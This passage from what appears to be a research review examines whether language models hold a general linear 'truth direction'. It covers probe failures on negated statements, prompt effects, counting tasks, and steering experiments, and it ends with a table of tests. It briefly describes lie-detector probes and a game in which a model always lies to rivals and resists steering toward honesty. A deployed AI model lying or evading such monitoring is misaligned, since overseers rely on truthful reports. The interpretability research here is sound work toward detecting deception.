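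The change between layers is also relevant to a dispute about why probes fail on "not". Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with mixed results in between. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the models rather than to inadequate probing methods. But they tested one layer per model and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. In Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally long, so small differences between topics could determine whether a probe succeeds. The probes succeeded there on four of the six topics. Weaker models may lack a general direction or form it in a later layer than the one tested.

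### Instructions and harder statements

Most of these experiments presented bare statements. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", the truth directions fitted with the question were almost perpendicular to those fitted on bare statements. Directions fitted with different wordings of the question were very similar.

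Several controls narrowed down the cause. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Leaving out "Answer" gave directions close to those for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to shift them much. A meaningless opening such as "Green table running bright", followed by the same "Answer:", also shifted the directions, though less. But only prompts that asked for a judgement made probes transfer better between tasks. For example, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts, but adding the question raised its average AUROC to 0.96.

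A direction that handles "not" may still fail on other statements whose truth the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Performance began to drop at three cities, and the reason may be that the model can check two cities individually without counting. Arithmetic showed a similar decline, and even a probe trained on expressions with two operations stayed below 0.65 on those with three.

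These statements also get longer as they get harder, so length could account for some of the decline. Poulis and colleagues also did not examine the models' answers. If a model can't count the German cities correctly, its activations can't reliably indicate whether the statement is true, and the failure comes from the model's limited ability rather than from the direction.

### Does the model use the general direction?

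The results so far concern separation and tracking. The first version of *Truth is Universal* does not test whether changing the directions changes the model's answers, but Marks and Tegmark had already run a similar experiment. Their direction was the difference in average activations between true and false statements. Under the two-direction model, this difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements alone. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-sensitive parts cancel, leaving 2t_G.

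They then asked Llama 2 models whether translations of Spanish words were true or false. They added the direction to a model's activations while it processed false statements and subtracted it while it processed true ones. They measured the change in the average difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) and divided it by the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the average difference is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, a gap of 1.6. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones.

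| Statements used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative, about cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Affirmative and negated, about cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Adding negated statements made the direction more effective, and the direction worked on translations even though it came from statements about cities. This is good evidence that the models use something close to the general direction. But the last row is a reason for caution, because the direction for probable text classifies truth poorly and still had a substantial effect on the answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because probability and truth are strongly correlated for the translations.

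This intervention used only affirmative statements, for which t_G and t_P both point from false to true, so an effect can't show which direction the model relies on. The decisive experiment would add each direction while the model judges negated statements. Adding t_G should then make false statements look true, and adding t_P should make true statements look false.

Classification accuracy was also a poor guide to a direction's effect. Logistic regression trained on affirmative and negated statements classified the translations about as well as the difference in averages did, but shifting the 13B model along the logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. In Jayabahu's game, a direction could be used to read the secret bit perfectly, yet small shifts along it never made a model that always lied to rivals answer truthfully in 1,000 trials per setting.

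*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence from interventions. It compared directions that work for many kinds of truth, such as logical, fictional and ethical truth, with directions specific to one kind. Shifting a model along a specific direction increased its confidence in correct answers, while shifting it along the general direction slightly reduced performance. The paper suggests that models may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers. This is a reason to doubt t_G, but it does not refute the evidence from Marks and Tegmark, because the paper's general direction spans kinds of truth rather than polarities.

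Vicidomini intervened in six models after the layer where truth was easiest to read, removing the part of the MLP layers' output that lay along the truth axis. This made truth easier to read in later layers in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.014 AUROC on average, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The experiment measured what a probe could read, not what the models answered. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) did change outputs, by shifting five multilingual models along a direction for negation. This made the models add or drop a negation far more often than random directions of the same size, which never made them add one and made them drop one in at most 8% of cases. Such a direction controls whether a sentence contains "not" rather than whether it is true.

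The refit check also showed that t_G and t_P are not the only directions a probe can use. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, probably by using features specific to that topic. Ying and colleagues found at least five mutually perpendicular directions that each classified all the kinds of truth they tested well, so a "general truth direction" need not be unique.

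### The results of the tests

The table shows how these studies tested the claim that one general direction separates true from false statements with and without "not". The last row also covers compliance. Most of the lie detectors described earlier failed on compliance, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude it from their definition of truth.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negated statements, where truth and matching disagree | passed | AUROC of 0.954, against 0.079 for the affirmative axis |
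| Topics absent from training | passed | high accuracy for both polarities on six topics |
| Shuffled labels | passed by the affirmative axis, never faced by the general one | 0.938, against an average of 0.588 |
| Network with random weights | passed on affirmative statements, never faced on negated ones | 1.0, against 0.50–0.58 |
| Information added to the affirmative axis, in bits | never faced | none |
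| Other layers | failed in early layers, passed from the middle onwards | 10% of truth-related variance at layer 7, about 33% at layer 12 |
| Prompts that ask for a judgement | failed as a claim about one fixed direction | directions almost perpendicular to those for bare statements |
| Counting and longer arithmetic | failed | AUROC of 0.57 from two cities to five |
| Removal followed by a new probe | failed | statements about cities still separable |
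| Changing the model's verdict on affirmative statements | passed, but a direction for probable text also had a large effect | effects of 0.81–0.97, against 0.27–0.70 |
| Changing the model's verdict on negated statements | never faced | none |
| Truth against what people commonly believe | never faced | only uncontroversial facts in the main datasets |
| Truth against compliance with an instruction | never faced by this direction | no such instructions in the main datasets |
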